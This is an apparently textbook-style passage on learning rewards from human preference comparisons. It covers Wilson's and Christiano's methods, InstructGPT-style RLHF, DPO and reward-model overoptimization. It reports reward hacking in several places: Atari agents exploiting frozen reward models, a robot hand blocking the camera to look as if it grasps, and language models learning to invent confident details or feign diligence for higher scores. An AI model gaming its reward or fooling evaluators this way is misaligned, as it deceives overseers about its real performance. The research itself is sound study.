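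On the acrobot, 25 random questions were enough to find the target, which left little room for improvement. The bicycle was easy for a different reason. From most positions a bicycle goes into a spiral that no rider can stop, and then good and bad policies look alike. The researchers therefore started the clips only from positions close to balance, and made them long enough to cover a few seconds of riding. Bad policies were soon easy to recognize under these conditions, and good ones weren't rare. This choice of starting positions removed much of the need to choose questions carefully.

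Both kinds of rule are still in use. According to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), rules based on disagreement are the most common for large neural networks, while rules based on expected information are the most common where there are fewer unknowns. Their benefit still varies. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters on comparisons between the models' own answers. A rule based on uncertainty took about 20 times as long per round as random choice and brought almost no gain in how often judges preferred the trained model. They suggest that the models' answers already offer enough useful contrasts, which resembles what happened with the bicycle.

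A badly chosen rule can even be worse than choosing at random. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), some rules for choosing pairs of answers beat random choice, but others that looked for the best answers did worse, because two good answers differ so little that comparing them gives little information.

### An expert made to fit the model

A program answered all of these questions in place of a person. It knew the target policy, measured distances with the formula above, and made errors according to the probit rule, so the learner's human model was exactly right. This is a fair test of the calculations, and the mountain car result shows that they can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. But the experiments don't test whether people judge clips this way. Christiano and colleagues, who later showed similar clips to paid raters, thought it unclear whether Wilson's method would work with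 real people or on complex tasks.

People probably don't weigh gaps in position and speed equally. A cyclist leaning two degrees too far may matter more than a large steering error, and the designer has to build that knowledge into the distance. Wirth and colleagues consider a meaningful distance hard to define in many domains, especially when it takes many numbers to describe the situation or when numbers don't describe it well. The other direct approach in their survey, by Busa-Fekete and colleagues, avoids distances by having the expert compare runs of the policies, but the expert has to give new answers for every pair of policies.

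The method also needs a simulator that can start from any situation, both to make the two clips and to estimate how far each candidate policy would end up from them. Few real robots can return to exactly the same position and speed. But the clips need a common start to make the comparison fair. If one began beside the desk and the other at the coffee machine, the expert might prefer the first only because the robot started closer to its goal.

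An, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, also measure how close a policy is to a clip, but without a simulator. For each situation in a recorded clip, they measure how far the policy's action would be from the recorded one. The policy should be closer to the clip people preferred than to the other, and the two clips can start anywhere. To learn more from a few hundred answers or fewer, they first train a network to predict people's choices, then use it to label a large store of clips.

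An and colleagues used 100 human comparisons for each set of recordings on tasks in which a simulated robotic hand manipulates a pen. Their policies scored about 76 on average, where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. The better of two methods that first fitted a reward function scored 48. So training a policy to stay close to preferred clips can work with human answers, although their algorithm differs from Wilson's and has no model of human error. One of the rival methods also did much worse when a program gave the answers instead of people, which suggests that the two kinds of judge are not interchangeable.

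### Behaviour better than the target

Christiano and colleagues describe Wilson's model as one in which the reward is closeness to the target policy. On that reading, a perfect copy earns the highest possible reward. Suppose the coffee robot learns to accelerate so smoothly that it can go fast from the start without spilling. Its run is still at a distance of 3 from the expert's, the same as the fast run that spills. Including the amount of coffee in the cup in the distance measure would only partly help, because the robot would still lose reward for arriving early.

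A real expert would probably prefer the smooth run, and the machine would then shift its estimate towards a faster target. It would have learned something useful, but only by wrongly treating the answer as evidence of how the expert would have driven. A similar problem arises when two behaviours are equally good. If the robot can pass a table on the left or the right, a single target that goes left makes every run on the right look like an error. Wilson's experiments could not reveal either problem because the researchers had designed target policies that were already close to the best possible.

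*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) also compares behaviour with an ideal, but avoids this problem. It measures a clip's regret, which is how much return its actions give up compared with the best policy. Two different actions that are both optimal have zero regret. In a grid world, regret predicted people's choices between clips better than the sum of rewards within each clip did. However, the best policy depends on a reward function, so the machine still has to learn one.

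### The case for short clips

Akrour describes behaviour by the share of time a robot spends in each state, and these shares mean little unless the run is long enough for them to settle. Wilson and colleagues' method doesn't need long runs, and they argued that an expert can take in a pair of short clips more easily than whole solutions. The machine can also choose where the clips start, so it can show the expert the car at the bottom of the valley without the rest of the drive.

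Short clips work particularly well when the expert judges them against a target policy. Two steps of a coffee run don't show whether the coffee arrives, so an expert who had to judge results would have little evidence, but one who would have set off slowly can recognise a slow start at once. The expert needs to know what to do from wherever the clip begins, which may be a position that no competent driver would get into.

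Shorter clips are not always better, even when the expert's attention is scarce. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from teachers who disagree, includes a test with a fixed number of questions. In that test, picking the most uncertain pairs of clips was only modestly better than picking at random, and the amount of behaviour each question covered mattered significantly more.

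## Christiano's approach: fitting a reward function to comparisons of clips

A machine that learns an Atari game by trial and error may need thousands of hours of play, far more than a person could watch. Paul Christiano of OpenAI, Jan Leike of DeepMind and four colleagues therefore had people judge a small sample of the play, and trained a neural network to predict their judgements. The machine then learned from the network's predictions as if they were rewards. In one Atari run, the researchers collected 5,500 comparisons, each between two clips of 25 time steps. The clips totalled 275,000 steps out of 50 million, or about 0.5%. Developers later adapted the method to language models.

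### Three processes at once

The method uses two neural networks. One is the policy, and the other is the reward model, which takes a situation and an action and returns an estimate of the reward. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the sum of the predicted rewards.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from the resulting trajectories and sends them to a person.
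3. The program refits the reward model as the answers arrive.

The person watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell", which takes three to five seconds on average. The program discards every "can't tell" and counts a tie as half a vote for each clip.

The policy acts at random at first, and in the robot tasks a quarter of all the questions are about clips from this stage. The rate of questions then falls, reaching half its original level after two million time steps. The early answers provide an initial reward for the policy to maximize, and the later ones keep the reward model up to date as the policy starts to behave in new ways.

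The policy's goal changes slightly each time the reward model does, so Christiano and colleagues chose reinforcement-learning algorithms that had handled changing rewards well in earlier work. They also shifted and rescaled the predicted rewards, since comparisons depend only on differences in return and so do not determine the zero point.

### The loss for one comparison

The reward model has no correct rewards to learn from, only answers, so the program trains it to predict the answers. For clips A and B, it adds up the predicted rewards along each clip and applies the noisy-choice rule with β = 1. This assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. The loss measures how badly the prediction fits the answer:

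loss = −[ v(A)·ln P(A) + v(B)·ln P(B) ]

Here P(A) is the predicted chance that the person picks A, and v(A) is 1 if the person picked A, 0 if the person picked B, and ½ for a tie. The program adds up the loss over the comparisons and adjusts the network to reduce the total.

Suppose the reward model gives the fast coffee run a return of 3 and the slow run a return of 1, so the predicted chance that the person picks the fast run is 0.88. If the person picks the fast run, the loss is −ln 0.88, or 0.13. If the person picks the slow run, the loss is −ln 0.12, or 2.13, and the program lowers the predicted rewards along the fast clip and raises them along the slow one. The size of the adjustment is proportional to the predicted chance of the answer the person did not give, so the surprising answer changes the network about seven times as much as the expected one (0.88 against 0.12).

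One answer does not show which moment of the clip the person liked. But over hundreds of answers, spilled coffee will turn up mostly in the clips the person rejected, and the network can keep the loss low only by giving spills a low reward. A network could also memorise a few hundred answers. To prevent this, the researchers held back about 37% of the answers, and penalised large weights more heavily when the network predicted those answers much worse than the ones it had trained on.

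### Allowing for random answers

Under the noisy-choice rule, people almost never err when the gap between two clips is large. Real people sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of all answers are random. A random answer favours A half of the time, so the predicted chance becomes

0.9·P(A) + 0.05

| The person picks | Chance under the plain rule | Loss | Chance with 10% random answers | Loss |
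|---|---|---|---|---|
| the fast run | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| the slow run | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.16 | 1.85 |

The correction changes little here, but it matters when the gap between predicted returns is large. If the gap is 10 and the person picks the worse clip, the loss is 10 under the plain rule and only 3 with the correction. Such an answer also barely changes the corrected network, because it counts as a random error under the model. Akrour's threshold model assumed the opposite, that people never err once the gap is large enough.

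### Three reward models and their disagreements

The program trains three reward models and averages their rescaled predictions. Each model learns from its own random sample of the answers, in which some answers appear several times and others not at all. The models' predictions should agree where the answers provide enough evidence, but may differ elsewhere.

The program uses these differences to choose its questions. It draws ten times as many pairs of clips as the person will see, has each model predict the answer for every pair, and sends the person the pairs on which the predictions vary most. Suppose the models give the left clip chances of being preferred of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in one pair, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 in another. Both sets average 0.5, but the program sends the first pair, where any answer will count against at least one model. Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation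 and would have preferred to calculate how useful each answer would be, as Akrour's APRIL tried to do.

### What came from Akrour and Wilson

Christiano and colleagues followed Akrour's overall plan, which was to learn from a person's judgements how to score behaviour, search for behaviour with a high score, and ask the person again. Akrour's robots scored behaviour with a weighted sum of fixed features, which was enough for small tasks. Christiano's team replaced the sum with a neural network that could work from the pixels of a game, and had people compare clips instead of whole runs. Their method needed about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's, but less than ten times as much of people's time.

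The question of which of two short clips is better came from Wilson. But Christiano's clips usually began in different situations, which can make a comparison unfair. Christiano therefore instructed people comparing clips of Atari games to ignore how many lives the machine had left and which level it had reached.

Christiano and colleagues also dropped Wilson's target policy. Their machine searches for the behaviour that earns the most predicted reward, so it can do better than anything the person had in mind. They describe their method as a special case of CIRL in which the person can act only by stating preferences.

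### Eight simulated robots

The researchers started with tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the machine and used only to measure the result. They also removed other clues to the goal. A simulation normally ends when the robot falls over, for example, and the machine could learn from that what to avoid.

Contractors who knew nothing about the method compared the clips for most of the robot tasks. They were asked to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and given a short guide for each task. For a one-legged hopping robot, the first priority was moving to the right, and they used height to choose between clips that were about equal. For comparison, a program judged clips without error, using the hidden reward function.

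With 700 answers, the machine nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on all eight tasks. With 1,400 answers from the program, it did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers suggest that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually leads to reward later, which makes learning easier. Answers from people ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful.

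People did better than the program in one task, which involved a four-legged robot called Ant. The guide told contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this turned out to be a good way of teaching it to walk. The hidden reward function also contained a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less.

These results come from a single run per task with human answers, and one of the researchers did the judging in two of the eight tasks. The contractors also followed a guide that resembled the hidden reward function. The experiment therefore shows that a machine can learn a stated goal from people's judgements, but it did not test whether a machine can learn what the contractors themselves wanted.

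### Seven Atari games

The games were harder. With 3,300 answers from the program, the machine matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert it learned more slowly but ended up near that level, and on Space Invaders and Breakout it improved a great deal but never reached it. People gave 5,500 answers per game. In most games, training on their answers worked about as well as training on the same number from the program, or slightly worse, and often about as well as training on 40% fewer of the program's answers. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the shortfall came from human error, differences between contractors, and answers that arrived in bursts.

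The exception was Enduro, a racing game in which the machine taught by the contractors did better than the same kind of machine trained on the real score. The player scores by overtaking other cars. A machine that drives at random hardly ever does this, so the score gives it little to learn from. The contractors, however, preferred any clip in which the car made progress towards overtaking.

In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks. When trained on human answers, the machine never learned to finish the first level. The researchers thought a clip of less than two seconds might be too confusing to judge in this game.

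Giving the 5,000 or so answers for one game took about five hours. That time would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Christiano and colleagues concluded that cutting the number of answers much further would save little money.

### A backflip from 900 answers

The researchers then taught three behaviours for which no reward function existed. The hopping robot learned to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time, from 900 answers given in less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 answers. In Enduro, the machine learned from about 1,300 answers to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background disrupted this.

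OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours while the person answered. The team also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which worked but produced a less elegant backflip. For the backflip, the researchers compared the clips themselves, so the result doesn't show how well someone new to the method could teach a new behaviour.

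### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues also tested the method with one part removed at a time, using the program as the judge. The robots learned much less from each answer when the comparisons were between single frames instead of clips. A longer clip gave more information per question but less per frame. People needed a moment to understand even a very short clip, so the researchers chose the shortest length beyond which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

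In another version, the reward model learned from the true total reward of each clip instead of from comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In the games, neither method was consistently better. Choosing questions by disagreement did worse on some tasks than choosing them at random.

In one version, people made all their comparisons at the start, before the machine had learned anything. In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. Some machines trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. They kept up endless rallies, repeating the same sequence of shots.

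Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, explain that the machine keeps exploring after people stop comparing clips. The reward model must then estimate rewards for situations nobody has judged, sometimes far too high. A beginner at Pong misses most balls, so the early clips probably taught the reward model that missing is bad but taught it very little about winning.

A fixed reward model is therefore reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have judged. Reinforcement learning moves the machine away from that behaviour, towards whatever has the highest predicted reward, and if the model overestimates the reward for some behaviour, the machine is likely to find it. Suppose the early clips of the coffee robot show it either standing still or driving towards the desk, and the person prefers the driving. The reward model may learn that movement is good, and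 the robot may then circle the desk forever without delivering the coffee. Asking the person to compare a clip of the circling with another clip could correct the mistake, but only if the person is still answering.

### Demonstrations and comparisons together

Comparisons provide little information if every clip shows failure. This can happen in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to get past a long series of obstacles before scoring at all. Comparisons also convey only a few hundred bits per hour. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) therefore combined them with demonstrations.

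An expert game tester first played three to nine rounds of each of nine games. The machine learned to imitate this play, then improved through comparisons much as in the 2017 method. In some runs, the program also paired each early clip of the machine's play with one of the expert's and recorded the expert's as better. The first 500 questions thus yielded 1,000 extra comparisons without any human work. Ibarz and colleagues also returned to a single reward model and randomly chosen questions, because choosing questions by disagreement slowed training without improving results.

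With about 1,000 comparisons, the machine outperformed imitation alone in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Without demonstrations, the machine made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye.

| Game | Expert's average score | Machine's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 |
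| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 |

The machine's scores in the table come from runs that used 6,800 simulated answers and the automatic comparisons. In Pong and Enduro, it did far better than the expert it first imitated, which imitation alone could not have achieved. In Seaquest, it never learned to bring its submarine up for air, because it earned more by shooting until the air ran out. The comparisons also did not show how much more rescuing all the divers is worth than shooting fish, because a judge who never errs gives the same answer for 11 points against 10 as for 100 against 10.

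### Helpful and harmful hints from people

Ibarz and colleagues also had contractors judge the clips. The contractors did better than the program in only one game, Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Between 5% and 10% of their answers were wrong. The assumption that a tenth of answers are random implies that at least 5% are wrong, so it was about right or slightly optimistic. Mistakes at this rate did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

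The contractors' hints also did harm. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the machine could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and taking an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips where the character died, although dying doesn't lower the real score, and the machine became passive. They also preferred clips where the machine seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and it got stuck repeating those movements.

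Similar hints had helped with Ant and Enduro in 2017. The difference seems to be whether the machine can collect the reward for the hint without reaching the goal. In Enduro, a car that keeps making progress towards overtaking will eventually overtake, but a Pong player can hit balls forever without winning a point.

### Exploiting a finished reward model

The reward model behind the endless Pong rallies had been trained only on a beginner's play. Ibarz and colleagues tested a better one by taking the reward model from the most successful run in each game, no longer updating it, and using it to train a new machine from scratch. The new machine did not do significantly better in any game than one whose reward model had developed alongside it, even though a fully trained reward model should make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted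 reward rose during training while the actual score collapsed.

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, describes what the machines did. In Hero, the machine fired shots that just missed a spider, which the reward model counted as hits. In Montezuma's Revenge, it made a movement that looked like the start of grabbing a key, and in Private Eye, it went through the motions of catching a suspect. Each time, the reward model gave the reward slightly too early, for an action that usually comes just before success. This didn't affect the first machine, which usually went on to succeed, but the second learned to collect the reward and stop there.

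Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. When people or the program kept comparing clips, the score sometimes dipped while the predicted reward rose, but then recovered, because they soon compared clips of the exploit with others and chose the others. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) nevertheless says that uncertainty about whether such exploits can be overcome in practice may be the approach's greatest weakness.

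Continued feedback helps only if the people comparing clips can see that something is wrong. OpenAI describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. People preferred those clips. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. Without that change, more comparisons would have made the problem worse, because the reward model had already learned correctly which clips people would prefer. A real robot may also carry out a harmful exploit many times before anyone sees a clip of it.

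### Who answers the questions now

Later researchers found ways to learn from fewer answers. In PEBBLE, a method from 2021, the machine first explores by itself to find varied behaviour to ask about. It also keeps all its past experience and recalculates the rewards whenever the reward model changes. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared PEBBLE with an updated version of Christiano's method on four simulated robot tasks, using simulated judges with various human weaknesses. For example, one judge gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, and another gave most weight to the end of the clip. PEBBLE did better in most cases, but both methods often did badly when the judge gave wrong answers. Choosing questions by disagreement beat choosing them at random in a walking task with a four-legged robot, unlike in Atari.

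*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) observes that most robotics studies of this kind replace human answers with a known reward function, because human answers cost too much. When people take part, the tests are small. For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers gave 400 answers about a simulated robot that had to open a window. PEBBLE struggled with so few answers, while a method that learned only a correction to a rough hand-written reward did better. The volunteers could see each clip's true total reward above the picture as a guide, which probably made their answers more consistent.

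The problem of early answers also remains. Heo (2026), in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*, asks people about behaviour that the current policy is likely to produce. Alone, this rule can make the reward model fit early answers too closely and overestimate rewards, so the method resets the model when there are signs of this. Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2026), in *DAPPER*, have people compare behaviour from different policies, as Driss and colleagues do in PB², so that the clips are easier to tell apart.

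The 2017 method is too slow for real robots, because the policy needs far more practice than a physical arm can get. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) also found it hard to say which of two long runs was better overall. In one pair, the robot picked up toast with its gripper instead of the spatula in the first run, which is unhygienic, and used the spatula but dropped the toast in the second. They therefore let people name their own criteria, such as speed or hygiene, and compare the runs on each. In the toast task, 295 pairs of runs produced 1,477 judgements under 41 different labels.

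The reward model then scores every recorded run on each criterion. The policy learns which actions go with which scores, and the user sets the scores high. Across four tasks with a real robot arm, this method outperformed the next best by 38 percentage points. Some of the gain may come from collecting more judgements per pair. In one simulated task, when the researchers gave both methods the same number of judgements, overall comparisons led to 79% success and separate criteria to 84%, a difference within the margin of error.

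Other teams keep the comparisons but reduce the human work. In *Preference VLM* (2025), models that process both images and text make some of the comparisons. In *Robometer* (2026), Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained a general reward model for robots on more than a million recorded runs. They generated the comparisons automatically by pairing successful runs with failed ones or with runs of a different task, and by playing parts of successful videos backwards to imitate a robot undoing its own work. Robots that used this model succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as robots that used the best alternatives. These automatic comparisons can teach a robot whether it has completed a task, but not which of two successful ways of doing it a particular person would prefer.

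Some researchers have turned to other kinds of feedback. In *OHP-RL* (2026), a person watches a real robot practise and takes over when it goes wrong, and the robot treats each intervention as a sign of what the person prefers. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Peel with a Knife*, went back to scores. An expert graded the thickness of the peel every half second and then the whole peel, and a reward model fitted to these grades improved the robot's performance by up to 40%. The grades came from one expert using a fixed set of rules, so the robot learned that expert's standard for a well-peeled potato.

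## Preference learning in the training of language models

In 2019, Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI tried the method for clips on language models. A language model continues a text by choosing one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model is the policy, the prompt is the situation it starts from, and the answer is the behaviour that people judge.

### From clips to summaries

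Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started with GPT-2, which had learned to predict text from web pages. Paid raters read the opening of a passage and picked the best of four continuations. After training on 5,000 such choices, the model could continue a story in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and raters preferred its continuations to the original model's at least 86% of the time.

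Training worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 choices by raters, the model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source and skip irrelevant openings. The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. Some raters may have looked for copied sentences as a quick check of accuracy. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to the first three sentences of the source. On one set of summaries, the researchers agreed with the raters only 46% of the time and with each other about 60% of the time.

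For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues worked more closely with their raters, writing detailed instructions, answering questions in a shared chat room and giving regular feedback. Raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, slightly more than the researchers agreed with each other. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 65,000 comparisons, wrote summaries of Reddit posts that raters preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. Part of the gain came from writing longer summaries, and the preference for the models trained on comparisons fell by about five percentage points once the researchers corrected for length.

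### The three steps

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to almost any request. They trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in three steps that became the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts. GPT-3 learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts, which produced the starting model.
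2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A reward model learned to predict which answer in each pair they preferred.
3. The starting model answered a further 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted it to raise the reward model's scores.

The reward model is itself a language model whose last layer outputs a number instead of the next token, so it has already learned a good deal about language before it is trained on comparisons. Its loss is the one Christiano's team used for clips, without the allowance for people sometimes choosing at random. A ranking of nine answers to a prompt gives 36 pairs, but these overlap so much that the reward model overfitted when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all prompts together. They solved this by training on all the pairs from one prompt at once.

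Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The largest InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, its answers contained made-up facts in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

### The penalty for drift

Christiano's robots began with random behaviour, so there was no reason to keep them close to it. A language model starts with fluent text, which it can lose if it does nothing but chase a high score. The third step therefore maximises

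average of [ r(x, y) − λ · ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, r is the reward model's score, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives this answer. The starting model is π₀, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (λ replaces the papers' β, which is also the usual letter for the rationality parameter.) The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from π₀, in units called nats.

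Suppose someone asks a chatbot why their coffee tastes bitter. The starting model can give only two answers: a short one that says the beans are the cause, with probability 0.6, and a fuller one that also mentions the water temperature, with probability 0.4. The reward model assigns a score of 1 to the short answer and 2 to the fuller one.

| Strength of the penalty, λ | Chance of the fuller answer after training | Drift in nats |
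|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | over 0.999 | 0.92 |

With a weak penalty, the model almost always gives the higher-scoring answer, even though the reward model rated it only slightly better. A stronger penalty preserves some variety. In Ziegler's style experiments, the penalty was also part of the goal, because raters judged only the style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent.

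InstructGPT's objective also rewarded the model for predicting ordinary text, because RLHF had made the model worse at some standard language tests. The objective gives the model no reason to find out what a particular user wants, so some researchers propose replacing RLHF with assistance games.

### Direct preference optimization

The third step is expensive and often unstable, since the model has to produce new answers throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a program can reach the same objective from the comparisons alone. Their method, DPO, rests on a formula for the policy that maximises the objective:

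π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/λ ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to a prompt add up to 1. The formula produced the chances in the table, but for real prompts Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too long to compute. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = λ · ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + λ · ln Z(x)

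The noisy-choice rule depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so λ · ln Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. If h(y) stands for the remaining part, λ · ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), then

P(the person picks A) = 1 / [ 1 + exp( h(B) − h(A) ) ]

The loss is the same as for the reward model, but the program now adjusts the language model itself.

In the coffee example with λ = 1, training raises the probability of the fuller answer from 0.4 to 0.64 and lowers that of the short one from 0.6 to 0.36. The two values of h are then about 0.48 and −0.52. They differ by 1, as the rewards do, so the policy still contains a reward model. DPO keeps the noisy-choice rule and its assumptions about people, but removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning.

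Wilson's machine also learned a policy directly from comparisons, but it needed a measure of distance to a target, whereas DPO needs only the probabilities the two models give each answer. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of texts better than RLHF and did at least as well in summaries and simple dialogue.

### What the move to text changed

For language models, the reward model gives the whole answer one score, whereas for clips it added up rewards over time steps. It can therefore learn to score an answer on how well its parts fit together, but a low score doesn't show which sentence caused it.

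Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, much as Wilson's clips began in the same situation, so scores for different prompts can't be meaningfully compared. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the scores changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. If a poem written for one prompt scores 3 and a recipe written for another scores 2, the poem isn't necessarily the better answer.

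The timing of the comparisons also changed. People judged Christiano's clips throughout training, whereas most of the comparisons for InstructGPT came from answers written before the reinforcement learning began. Ziegler and colleagues had tried both approaches. Collecting comparisons during training made no difference for style, but for summaries of Reddit posts, 71% of the time raters preferred the model trained that way.

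The noisy-choice rule describes one person with one reward function, but InstructGPT's reward model learned from dozens of contractors, who agreed with each other on about 73% of pairs. The model gave each answer a single score regardless of who was judging. It generalised fairly well to new people. In a test on five groups of contractors, reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of choices by a group left out of their training, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

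These contractors also had to guess what the user who asked each question wanted, and sometimes had to judge claims they couldn't easily check. Written guidelines told them how to weigh one aim against another. During training they were to put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluation they were to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Their choices therefore reflect OpenAI's instructions as well as their own preferences. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as alignment with the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers.

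The judge can also be a language model, which reads a prompt with two answers and says which is better, often according to a written principle. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024), the judge is instructed to apply one principle regardless of the answer's other qualities and to reply only with A or B. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), developers use such judgements either to train a reward model or directly as rewards. With these labels, the noisy-choice rule describes a language model's choices, and people influence the result mainly through the judge's instructions and training.

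### When the score rises and the answers don't improve

A reward model fitted to old answers is as open to exploitation as the frozen reward models in the Atari games. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training models against an early reward model with weaker and weaker penalties for drift, then asking raters to judge the summaries. The summaries improved with a little optimization but got worse with more, and eventually the reward model's scores were inversely related to the raters' preferences.

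Tracing the whole curve with human raters would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a large "gold" reward model. Its judgements served as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on these labels, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. One way of optimising was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the drift in nats, the gold score follows

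best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b·ln d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. The first term is the real improvement, and the second is the damage, which grows faster. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, chosen only for illustration, the best of 10 answers has a gold score of 0.76. The score peaks at 0.83 for the best of 43 and falls to 0.16 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues found the first formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

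Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing. The penalty for drift only made the gold score level off earlier, as stopping training sooner would have done. DPO has the same problem, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

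More recently, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small models from the Qwen and Llama families against small reward models, and used two larger reward models to measure true quality, the "gold score". In one run, the gold score stopped rising after 370 of 600 steps while the small reward model's score kept going up. The share of the gain in the small reward model's score that had no counterpart in the gold score was 7% by step 50 and 39% by step 600. Across the four combinations of model and reward model, this share averaged between 41% and 66%. The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, which the researchers attribute to the penalty for drift.

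They then asked each model ordinary factual questions, and also questions about laws, novels and towns that don't exist.

| Language model | Reward model | Ordinary questions left unanswered | Invented details about things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none yet | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | none yet | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
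| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model checked facts. The Qwen reward model gave high scores to confident details, so the language models trained with it learned to make such details up. The Llama reward model gave high scores to answers that appeared diligent, so the language models trained with it learned to explain how one might look up the answer without giving it. Both reward models had been trained on the same pool of comparisons, and both predicted new ones correctly about 80% of the time. A developer who looked only at their accuracy would not have known that either had a fault, or which fault to expect.

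A reward model's accuracy on typical pairs can mislead because optimization soon moves the language model towards answers with very high scores. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that over-optimization comes mainly from the reward model's mistakes in ranking the best answers. In its calculations, a reward model that ranks only the top tenth correctly can still guide training almost perfectly. Errors that don't favour any behaviour are also harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged. An imperfect reward model therefore doesn't always produce a curve that rises and then falls.

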